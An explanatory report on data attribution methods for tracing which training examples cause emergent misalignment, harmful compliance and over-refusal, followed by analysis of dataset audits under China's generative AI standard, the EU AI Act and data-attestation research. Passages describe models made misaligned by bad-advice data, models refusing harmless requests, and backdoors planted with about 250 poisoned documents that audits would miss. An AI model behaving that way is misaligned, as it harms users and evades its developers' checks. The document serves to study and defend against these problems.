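Two correct training examples, or two harmful ones, can change a model by very different amounts. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behavior. TURF looks for correlations between features of prompts and responses, but most attribution methods aim to estimate an example's causal effect, meaning how the model would behave if the developer had left that example out.

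The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. But two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so measuring one example may take several runs, and measuring every example in a set of 100,000 would take at least 100,000. Other methods use less compute by estimating the contribution from an existing model.

### Influence functions

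The best-known estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use this form:

effect of removing z ≈ ∇φ(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained model's parameters and φ for the behavior of interest, expressed as a number, such as the probability of refusing a certain prompt. From right to left, the factors are:

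1. ∇ℓ(z, θ), the gradient of the loss on example z. At the end of training the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so this is the imbalance that removing z would leave.
2. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The Hessian measures how firmly the data holds the parameters in place, and its inverse converts the imbalance into a movement of the parameters.
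3. ∇φ(θ), which measures how much the behavior changes when the parameters move.

Take the prompt that appears 100 times, with 70 refusals and 30 answers, and give the model a single parameter, its log-odds of refusing. After training it refuses 70% of the time. At that point the refusal probability changes by 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 per unit of log-odds. Each of the 100 copies contributes 0.21 to H, which makes 21, and the gradient of the loss on one refusal is −0.3. Removing one refusal should therefore change the refusal probability by:

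0.21 · (1/21) · (−0.3) = −0.003

That gives 69.7%, which matches the exact answer, 69/99.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 7 billion rows and columns, so it is far too large to compute. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Gradient similarity takes less computation because it leaves out the Hessian and measures whether the gradients for z and φ point in similar directions.

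The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning often stops after one pass through the data, so the scores are only predictions. Researchers check them by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and comparing the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random examples.

### Why a group's effect differs from the sum

In this formula, the influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences. For the repeated prompt, removing 35 refusals should lower the refusal rate by 35 · 0.3 = 10.5 percentage points, to 59.5%. The true rate is 35/65, or 53.8%. The sum is too small because H still includes the removed examples.

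The error can be much larger when examples are redundant. Koh and colleagues derive a correction for removing k identical copies of an example from a linear classifier:

group effect ≈ (sum of the k influences) / (1 − k · s)

Here s is each copy's share of the Hessian in the direction that the example affects. Suppose two identical examples teach a model to answer a question about painkiller doses, and it answers 88% of the time. Each copy has a share of 45%, and the rest of the dataset has 10%. Each copy's influence is a drop of 0.2 in the log-odds of answering.

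| Removed | Answer rate predicted by the sum | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 88% |
| One copy | 86% | 84% |
| Both copies | 83% | 12% |

If a dataset contains only two examples that train a model to answer a question, and they are near copies, each has low influence because the other has nearly the same effect. A developer who deleted every example with low influence would delete both, and the model would stop answering the question.

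Adding up the effects of individual examples may predict a group's effect better in real datasets. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, choosing similar examples to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the groups in the same order. The predicted effects were usually too small, but they still identified the groups that mattered most. However, the models were simple logistic regressions, and Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the sum had the wrong sign.

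The same study also covered groups that arise naturally. In a dataset about chemicals that cause diseases, people had written rules that labeled text automatically. Rules that labeled more examples had more influence on test performance, but more accurate rules did not. Larger rules had more influence partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a large one changed the ratio between the two. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker contributed didn't predict that worker's influence. A worker's examples could improve performance on one genre of text and lower it on another.

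Another approach learns the effects from many retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of 50,000 labeled images. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's confidence from which training images were present:

predicted confidence = w₀ + w₁ · [image 1 present] + w₂ · [image 2 present] + …

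The predictions correlated almost perfectly with the results of new training runs (r > 0.99). For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the set, made networks misclassify the image. Mislabeling 35 training images had the same effect.

The weights depend on the size of the random subsets. In one case, subsets with 10% of the data revealed a group of near-duplicates that subsets with 50% had missed. If a test image has five near-duplicates in the training data, the effect of one is clearest when the other four are absent. All four are absent from about 6% of random subsets with half the data, but from about 66% of those with a tenth of it. An example's influence therefore depends on what else is in the dataset.

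Each network took 17 seconds to train, so 300,000 of them took about 59 days of computing on one GPU. It isn't feasible to train a large language model that many times.

### Unequal doses of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contain bad advice about cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

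The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all 5,900 examples and collect ten answers to each of 44 general questions.
2. Have another model score the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment, and count those below 3 as misaligned.
3. Define φ as the difference between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, so that the scores don't just reflect what all advice has in common. Then estimate each training example's influence on φ.
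4. Remove examples according to their scores and retrain, using four random starting points and three orders of the data, or 12 runs per condition.

The table shows the results for career advice. For comparison, the safety classifier WildGuard also ranked the examples by how harmful they looked.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | barely changed |
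| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the weakest fifth of the harmful examples raised misalignment by almost 10 percentage points, which wouldn't happen if the examples' effects simply added up. A model trained only on these weak examples still became misaligned, so they weren't harmless. They seem to have diluted the stronger examples, much as correct answers do when mixed with harmful ones.

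Experiments with smaller datasets support the same conclusion. Training on a random 5% of the examples caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. When Paulo and colleagues selected the 5%, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose. They also sorted the data by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, the rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth and about 20 points lower for the least influential. Misalignment didn't rise at every step in between, but the trend held across the whole range, so the scores were useful for more than finding a few extreme examples.

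Reading the examples only partly explains why some are more influential than others. In one of the ten most influential, the assistant advises a would-be programmer to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, it recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but sorting the data by a language model's scores for such qualities didn't work as well as sorting it by influence scores. The pattern also doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage to GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice.

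Even an almost perfect correctness label can miss these differences. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. But removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% ranked by WildGuard. Filtering with EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples, but those it removed had contributed more to the misalignment.

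The rankings transferred only partly to other models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten Qwen and Llama models, and in every one, removing the most influential fifth led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples often differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlations between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect. Rankings weren't clearly more similar between models from the same family.

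### Scoring examples against a concept

Influence functions can score training examples that share words with the test answer above examples that show the trait the developer cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces φ with the strength of an internal direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". The paper also tests two shortcuts that need no gradients. The simpler one, Vector Filter, scores an example by how far the model's activity on it points along that direction. The other, Projection Difference, takes that score and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have written itself.

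Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with the concept version, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the two gradient methods also need. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful data consisted of wrong answers to math problems.

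Kowal and colleagues used datasets that were half harmful and half benign. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model scored near 1 out of 100 after training on the full set and about ten times higher after training on the selected subset. Part of this difference probably comes from removing most of the benign examples, which dilute the effect of the harmful ones. Paulo and colleagues' datasets contained only bad advice, so their results are better evidence that some harmful examples affect a model more strongly than others.

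The scores also depended on the method. On three of the four datasets, scores from influence functions and from the concept version correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so "the most influential 10%" means little unless the developer names the method.

### Filtering real post-training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a problem that arose by accident, unlike experiments in which researchers mix good and bad data on purpose and know what to look for. After SFT, the model OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as one for false rumors about a competitor. After preference tuning, it often complied, but only if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

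Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on the new, compliant answers with its activity on the old refusals. They then searched the 378,000 preference pairs for those in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or crude request and the rejected answer refused. They tried three repairs, each followed by retraining:

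| Repair | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Drop the 4 worst of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't increase over-refusal on XSTest. Swapping the answers slightly lowered math performance. Dropping whole sources, which changes the mixture, worked best, although it probably also removed more data. The scores for individual pairs helped identify which sources to drop.

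Refusal may be an unusually easy behavior to trace. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven resulting behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using four kinds of method and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing random examples, with refusal as the main exception.

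Although fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", removing 10% of the dataset didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce how often the model used bold. Training only on coding problems produced most of the behaviors, but not refusal.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant-like training brings it out. If so, no small group of examples is responsible, and neither a per-example rule nor a ratio within the SFT data would change the habits much. They trained their version of the model on only 1% of the original data, so a longer run might behave differently.

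They also checked their methods on an easier problem, with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
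| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Reading the examples works best when bad ones are easy to recognize. EK-FAC did only a little better than chance here, although it had worked well in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. The classifier removed only 334 more risky examples than EK-FAC but left far less misalignment, so misalignment apparently depended more on which bad examples remained than on how many.

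### Correct refusals that teach the wrong lesson

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) applied attribution to a refusal dataset of 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 harmless prompts with answers. They fitted a simple formula that predicts a Llama model's tendency to refuse from 75 internal features, each with a rough label such as "violent scene requests". They then simulated one training step on each example and calculated how it would change the formula's weights.

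Many examples affected features that had little to do with their subject. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also made the model more likely to refuse requests about religious and ethnic groups, and less likely to refuse requests about copyright. Another example, a refusal to answer a crude question about anatomy, mainly made the model more likely to refuse ordinary requests for information.

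Habibi and colleagues removed the examples that mainly affected the wrong features, either automatically or after human review. They then tested the retrained models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from their reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
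| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review prevented ten unnecessary refusals, but also one correct refusal. Removing examples also changed the ratio of refusals to answers, and a lower share of refusals would reduce over-refusal by itself. Habibi and colleagues didn't test removing random examples of the same two kinds for comparison, and they trained each model only once. They call the result preliminary. The formula also predicted refusals only 64% to 70% of the time, so it misses much of what determines the model's behavior.

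### Topics whose share misleads

A topic's share of the data can also be a poor guide to what a model learns about it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) started with the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They extracted the main directions of change, found the conversations that activated each direction most and least strongly, and had a language model describe what those conversations had in common. For an early OLMo model, whose training data is public, they compared the descriptions with the topics in a sample of 3,000 examples.

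| Topic | Share of fine-tuning data | Directions about the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84% to 7.74% | 15 (1.5%) |
| Politics | 1.74% to 3.74% | 0 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10% to 0.13% | 3 (0.3%) |

Midjourney prompts had less than a tenth as much data as politics but more directions. Despite its mathematics examples, the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that having relevant data may not be enough to change behavior. The direction counts are small and depend on keywords in automatic descriptions, so they are weak evidence about any one topic. The model might also need little change to its weights for a topic it had already learned in pretraining.

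### Could influence replace counting?

A ratio such as "30% refusals" treats every example as one unit. Since examples differ in strength, a developer could instead weight each one by its estimated influence. If w_z is the influence of example z, the weighted share of a group G is:

share of G = (sum of |w_z| over G) / (sum of |w_z| over the whole dataset)

In the toy dataset of 300 refusals and 700 answers, the refusals' weighted share is 30% if all examples are equally strong. If the refusals are three times as strong as the answers, their share is 900/1,600, or 56%. If they are half as strong, it is 150/850, or 18%. The absolute values are needed because influence can be negative. Without them, two examples with influences of 3 and −2 would have shares of 300% and −200%.

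Scoring all 378,000 preference pairs cost Goodfire about $30 in computing with its own method, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language model that read each pair. At the same rate per example, the gradient method would cost about $1,900 for the 2.27 million examples in Olmo 3's SFT set, and more if those examples are longer. These costs aren't the main obstacle, but each behavior needs its own scores, because an example that strongly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may have a small or large effect on over-refusal. Checking the scores costs more than computing them because it takes repeated training runs.

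Error is a more serious problem. Rankings of examples differ somewhat between two runs of the same model, and rankings from two different models may be weakly or even negatively correlated. The same dataset could therefore meet a weighted target for one model and miss it for another. Summing over a large group averages out some of the random error, but it doesn't correct for redundancy.

The weights also change whenever the developer changes the dataset in response to them. In the painkiller example, deleting one of the two copies more than triples the estimated influence of the other. The developer would then have to retrain, recalculate every weight and check the target again, possibly many times. The weights also come from a trained model, so nobody could use them to check a new dataset before training on it. An ordinary ratio allows that check, which is one of its main advantages.

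Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that past influence is a poor guide to future value. An example that helped a model learn a skill may be of no further use, while another may become useful only later. They also distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the mixture, because an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others.

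Even a single document can be too large a unit for controlling a model's behavior. Matlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Using a refined influence score to choose about 2% of the tokens and penalizing them during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

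Matlin and colleagues still favor using attribution. They want researchers to find out what influential documents have in common, turn that into a rule for selecting new data, and test the rule against methods that need fewer resources. Each method should get the same total budget, which for the rule includes the resources spent finding it. Some systems already use influence to recalculate the weights of the pretraining mixture as the model changes, which avoids some of the problems with a fixed target. Papers on these systems report improvements for the same amount of computing, though not in every case.

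For a written specification, plain counts in well-chosen slices are the better unit. Attribution can help choose the slices and show reviewers where to look first, as it did with OLMo 2's harmful preference pairs. A developer can measure a source's effect by retraining without it. With 20 sources and three random seeds, that takes 60 runs plus three with the full mixture, which may be feasible on a small model. This kind of mixture ablation accounts for redundancy within a source, but two sources that teach the same thing can still mask each other's effects, so the developer would also need to remove similar sources together. The developer would then need to repeat the most important tests on the model that users will get.

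## What an audit of a dataset can establish

A developer who has written requirements for a dataset has to check whether the data meets them, and outsiders may want to check too. An auditor can read a sample, read everything, or test a claim about data that only the developer has seen. China's national standard for generative AI sets numbers for the first two checks, so we can work out what they establish.

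### China's national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation. In the table, "acceptable" means free of the harms the standard lists.

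| What the auditor checks | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Requirement |
| Ordinary annotations | A manual sample from every batch | Requirement |
| Safety annotations | A reviewer approves every item | Requirement |
| The model's answers | At least 90% acceptable | Requirement |
| At least 4,000 training items of each type, by hand | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
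| At least 10% of the training data, by machine | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer | At most 5% refused | Reference method |

The last four rows come from an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires developers to filter all their training data, but it doesn't require them to test the result on 4,000 items or reach 96%. An assessor who follows the appendix would fail a dataset that misses either pass mark. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which preceded the standard, set the minimum sizes of the test-question banks in its main text, but they are now in the appendix. CSET considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter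 rules, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The standard requires someone other than the annotator to approve, one by one, the annotations that teach safe behavior. For annotations that teach a model to perform tasks, it requires only a manual check of a sample from each batch. If the sample contains an inaccurate item, annotators must redo the batch. If it contains illegal or unhealthy content, the developer must discard the batch. How many errors this check catches depends on the sample size, which the standard doesn't set. If a batch of 1,000 items has 10 errors, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

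The standard has few requirements for the mix of data. Developers must use several sources for each language and each type of data, and if they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard doesn't set a target ratio of refusals to answers in the training data. Its appendix sets separate refusal rates for the trained model on the two question banks, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

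### The harms behind the pass rate

A pass rate, the share of sampled items that an audit finds acceptable, depends on what the auditor counts as bad. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine.

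CSET commented on an earlier version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. It wrote that the draft's main aim was to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, such as pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. According to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), Chinese companies may not let their models give answers that could lead people to question Party rule.

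An auditor in China might therefore reject an accurate political article that an auditor elsewhere would accept, so the same dataset could get two different pass rates. The standard does guard against some political over-refusal. Its bank of questions that a model should answer must include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused all such questions would probably fail.

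### What a sample of 4,000 can show

Suppose an auditor draws 4,000 items at random, judges every one correctly and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the whole dataset is bad, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)^4,000

If a random sample of 4,000 items contains no bad ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.075% of the dataset is bad. At that share, the chance of drawing a sample with no bad items is 5%. For a clean sample of n items, the limit is about 3/n. It hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a large dataset could still contain many bad items. In a dataset of 100 million items, 0.075% is 75,000.

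The appendix requires a pass rate of 96%, which allows 160 bad items among the 4,000 sampled. If exactly 160 are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the bad share of the dataset is 3.4% to 4.6%, or 3.4 to 4.6 million of its 100 million items. The sample is large enough to check whether the dataset meets the 96% threshold. A dataset that is 3% bad would almost always pass, and one that is 5% bad would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

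A random sample of 4,000 documents gives almost no information about very rare items. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 malicious documents to create a backdoor. If a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 such documents, the sample has about a 1% chance of including even one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 1.2 million.

The machine check covers 10% of the data, so it would include about 25 of the 250 documents. But its keywords and classifiers are meant to detect the listed harms, and a document that teaches a model to write gibberish after a trigger may contain none of them. The standard separately requires developers to inspect their models for backdoors.

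With 10 million items to check, sampling error is negligible, and the result depends mainly on the classifier. If it misses a share m of the bad items and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then:

share flagged = (1 − m) · p + f · (1 − p)

If 4% of a dataset is bad, a classifier that misses half of the bad items and never flags a good one would flag 2% of the data, and the dataset would just pass. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of good items would fail a perfect dataset. An auditor can correct for both kinds of error after measuring their rates on items that people have already judged, such as the manual sample.

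### Sampling each source separately

A dataset can have a high overall pass rate even if one of its sources is very bad. Suppose the 100 million items come from ten sources. Nine have 11 million items each, of which 0.1% are bad. The tenth is a forum with 1 million items, of which 30% are bad. Only 0.4% of all the items are bad, so a random sample would have a pass rate of about 99.6%.

Stratified sampling divides the data into slices, samples each one separately, and weights the results by the size of the slice. Here are the expected results from 4,000 items, with 95% margins of error:

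| | One random sample | 400 items from each source |
|---|---|---|
| Forum items checked | 40 | 400 |
| Bad forum items found | 12 | 120 |
| Margin for the forum's bad share | ±14 points | ±4.5 points |
| Margin for the overall bad share | ±0.20 points | ±0.11 points |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for the forum. It also improves the overall estimate, because more of the checking goes to the source that contributes most of the uncertainty. A different choice of slices could make the overall estimate worse.

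The Chinese standard's 5% limit applies to each source, so it would exclude this forum if the auditor sampled the forum separately. The standard doesn't set a sample size for this check. By the same calculation as before, finding no bad items in a sample of 59 is enough for 95% confidence that less than 5% of a source is bad.

Stratification can also help find rare documents if they are concentrated in particular sources. If all 250 malicious documents came from one website with 10,000 pages, a sample of 400 pages from that site would include about ten of them. But the auditor would need a reason to single out that site and would have to recognize the documents as malicious. Sampling by source won't reveal a correlation between, say, question format and refusal unless someone tabulates the two together.

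### Three hundred questions

The samples of questions used to test the trained model are much smaller. If a model refuses 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, its measured refusal rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. If it refuses 15 of the 300 questions it should answer, the measured rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%.

A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass the first test about 10% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail it about 15% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, an auditor would have to see no more than eight failures, a measured rate of at least 97.3%.

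The overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. The bank of questions to refuse must have at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. If one risk, such as the promotion of terrorism, has 20 of the 500 questions, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12, refuse the other 288 and pass with a refusal rate of 96%.

Setting a pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions per risk are too few to check whether a model meets it. Even if the model refused all 20, the auditor could be 95% confident only that its true refusal rate was above 86%. Showing a rate of 95% takes at least 59 questions per risk with no failures, or about 1,000 questions for all 17 risks. These figures apply only to questions like those in the bank, which may differ from what users ask.

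### Reading every item

Reviewing every item in a dataset eliminates sampling error, but reviewers still make mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of the items in a dataset of 1 million are bad, and reviewers miss 10% of the bad items and wrongly reject 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad items | Good items |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Rejected | 900 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 100 | 989,010 |

The review reduces the bad share to about 0.01% but leaves 100 bad items. About 92% of the rejected items are good. At 30 seconds per item, the review takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time reviewer.

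If the developer adds a second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and removes everything that either rejects, only about 10 bad items remain, but the number of good items lost roughly doubles to almost 20,000. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a subtle error is hard for anyone to notice. If the second reviewer misses half of the bad items the first missed, 50 remain.

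The good items that reviewers reject may matter more than the bad ones they miss. Reviewers are probably most likely to wrongly reject harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and those are the examples that reduce over-refusal. If the dataset has 20,000 such prompts and reviewers wrongly reject 8,000, the review removes 40% of them. A larger share of the remaining items would be good, but a model trained on them might refuse harmless requests more often. Counting these prompts before and after the review would reveal the loss.

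Reviewer error also distorts estimates from samples. With the same error rates, reviewers would flag about 44 items in a random sample of 4,000, about 40 of which would be good. The dataset would seem to be 1.1% bad instead of 0.1%. A developer can estimate both error rates by adding items with known answers to the review queue. With 300 known bad items, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

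### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the quality of data but gives no numbers. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and doesn't apply to chatbots in general. Paragraph 3, in the text as of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose, and complete and without errors "to the best extent possible". Datasets must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used.

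Freedom from errors is a per-example specification, while representativeness and statistical properties are distributional. The phrase "to the best extent possible" matters because no large dataset is free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page omits the phrase, but the Commission notes that its summaries aren't legally binding.

Developers may meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, which makes distributional requirements easier to satisfy. If one dataset is 80% men and another of the same size is 20% men, the two together are balanced. Combining datasets can't remove an error from either one.

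The article also relates these properties to the system's intended purpose, which seems to allow training data that deliberately differs from real use. If one real request in a thousand is harmful, a representative set of 1,000 prompts would have about one harmful prompt, far too few to teach a model when to refuse. A test set meant to estimate how often the model wrongly refuses users should resemble real traffic much more closely than the training data does.

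Article 10 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the act in July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the rules' start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

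A planned European standard may supply some of the missing detail. *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes a standard that would define metrics for representativeness, completeness and correctness. Without agreed metrics, an auditor has to choose the population to compare with, the groups to count and the size of an acceptable difference. Picard and colleagues made such choices for the sun's elevation in their railway images.

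### Checking a ratio without seeing the data

All of these checks require access to the data, which developers often keep private. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) notes that developers could in theory prove what data they had used, but typically made general claims in their documentation that nobody could verify. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still includes no ratio that an outsider could check, but anyone can download the data for Olmo 3 and count the examples.

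In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) compare three methods a developer could use to prove a ratio, such as the share of women in a dataset, without revealing the data. They call this attestation.

The first infers the ratio from the finished model. The verifier trains many small models on data with known ratios, then trains a classifier to recognize the required ratio from the weights in a model's first layer. Preparing 1,000 such models took between 50 minutes and about three hours on one GPU, plus up to another 200 minutes for the classifiers. In this experiment with census data, the researchers allowed the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of the models trained on other ratios:

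| Required share of women | Share of qualifying models accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% |

The method was perfect when the required share was 0% or 100%, where the ratio is also a rule for every record. At 50%, it rejected most of the models that met the requirement, even with a tolerance of ten percentage points. It did better on an X-ray dataset, accepting 53% of qualifying models at the same ratio.

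A dishonest developer can also fool the classifier by making small changes to the model's first layer. Duddu and colleagues trained the classifier to resist this attack and describe the result as robust. But the classifier still accepted more than 20% of the altered models for 9 of the 18 intermediate ratios they tested on census data.

The second method uses cryptography. The developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking parts and sends them to two separate servers. Neither server can read the data alone, but together they can compute the ratio and train the model. The result is exact as long as the servers follow the procedure and don't share their parts. Computing the ratio required only 0.01 gigabytes of communication, while training very small networks required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes. Proving that a particular model came from a dataset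 therefore takes far more communication than proving the dataset's ratio.

The third method combines the first two. The verifier starts with the classifier, and a developer who thinks a rejection is wrong can ask for the cryptographic check. This corrects wrong rejections, but it avoids few cryptographic checks when the ratio is near the middle of the range. When women make up 50% of the census data, 87% of honest developers would still need one.

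An attested ratio provides no evidence that individual examples are correct. The toy dataset with misplaced refusals would pass an attestation of 30% refusals. *Laminator* (2024) describes a more detailed attestation, in which secure hardware computes a property of the dataset and signs it together with a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data. The property can be the share of records with a given label in each subgroup. For refusal data, it could be separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. The accuracy of those rates would still depend on someone having labeled the prompts correctly.

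### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could show an auditor a good dataset and train the model on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to detect this. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the training settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The procedure has three main parts:

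1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset and uses it to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data would change the whole order, so it is very hard to find a different dataset that fits the same training run.
2. The verifier takes 1% of the examples from each segment of training and measures how well the checkpoints remember them. Memory should be strongest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that segment.
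3. The verifier looks for suspicious segments, such as those with unusually large changes in the weights, retrains the model on them, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

The measure of memory for an example d and a checkpoint W is:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

It is high when the model predicts d better than similar text it hasn't seen. These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any segments the verifier retrains.

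Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The memory test could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment. It can't detect undeclared additions, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Retraining did reveal a segment with 5% extra data from a different source (computer code).

The procedure can still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and Choi and colleagues warn that it can't detect small additions such as those used to insert backdoors. A developer who trained on 250 malicious documents and left them out of the declared dataset would probably pass. The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights.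 The procedure could give an auditor reasonable evidence that a declared dataset is mostly the one used in training, though not the mathematical guarantee of a cryptographic proof. The auditor could then check the ratios and sample the examples directly.

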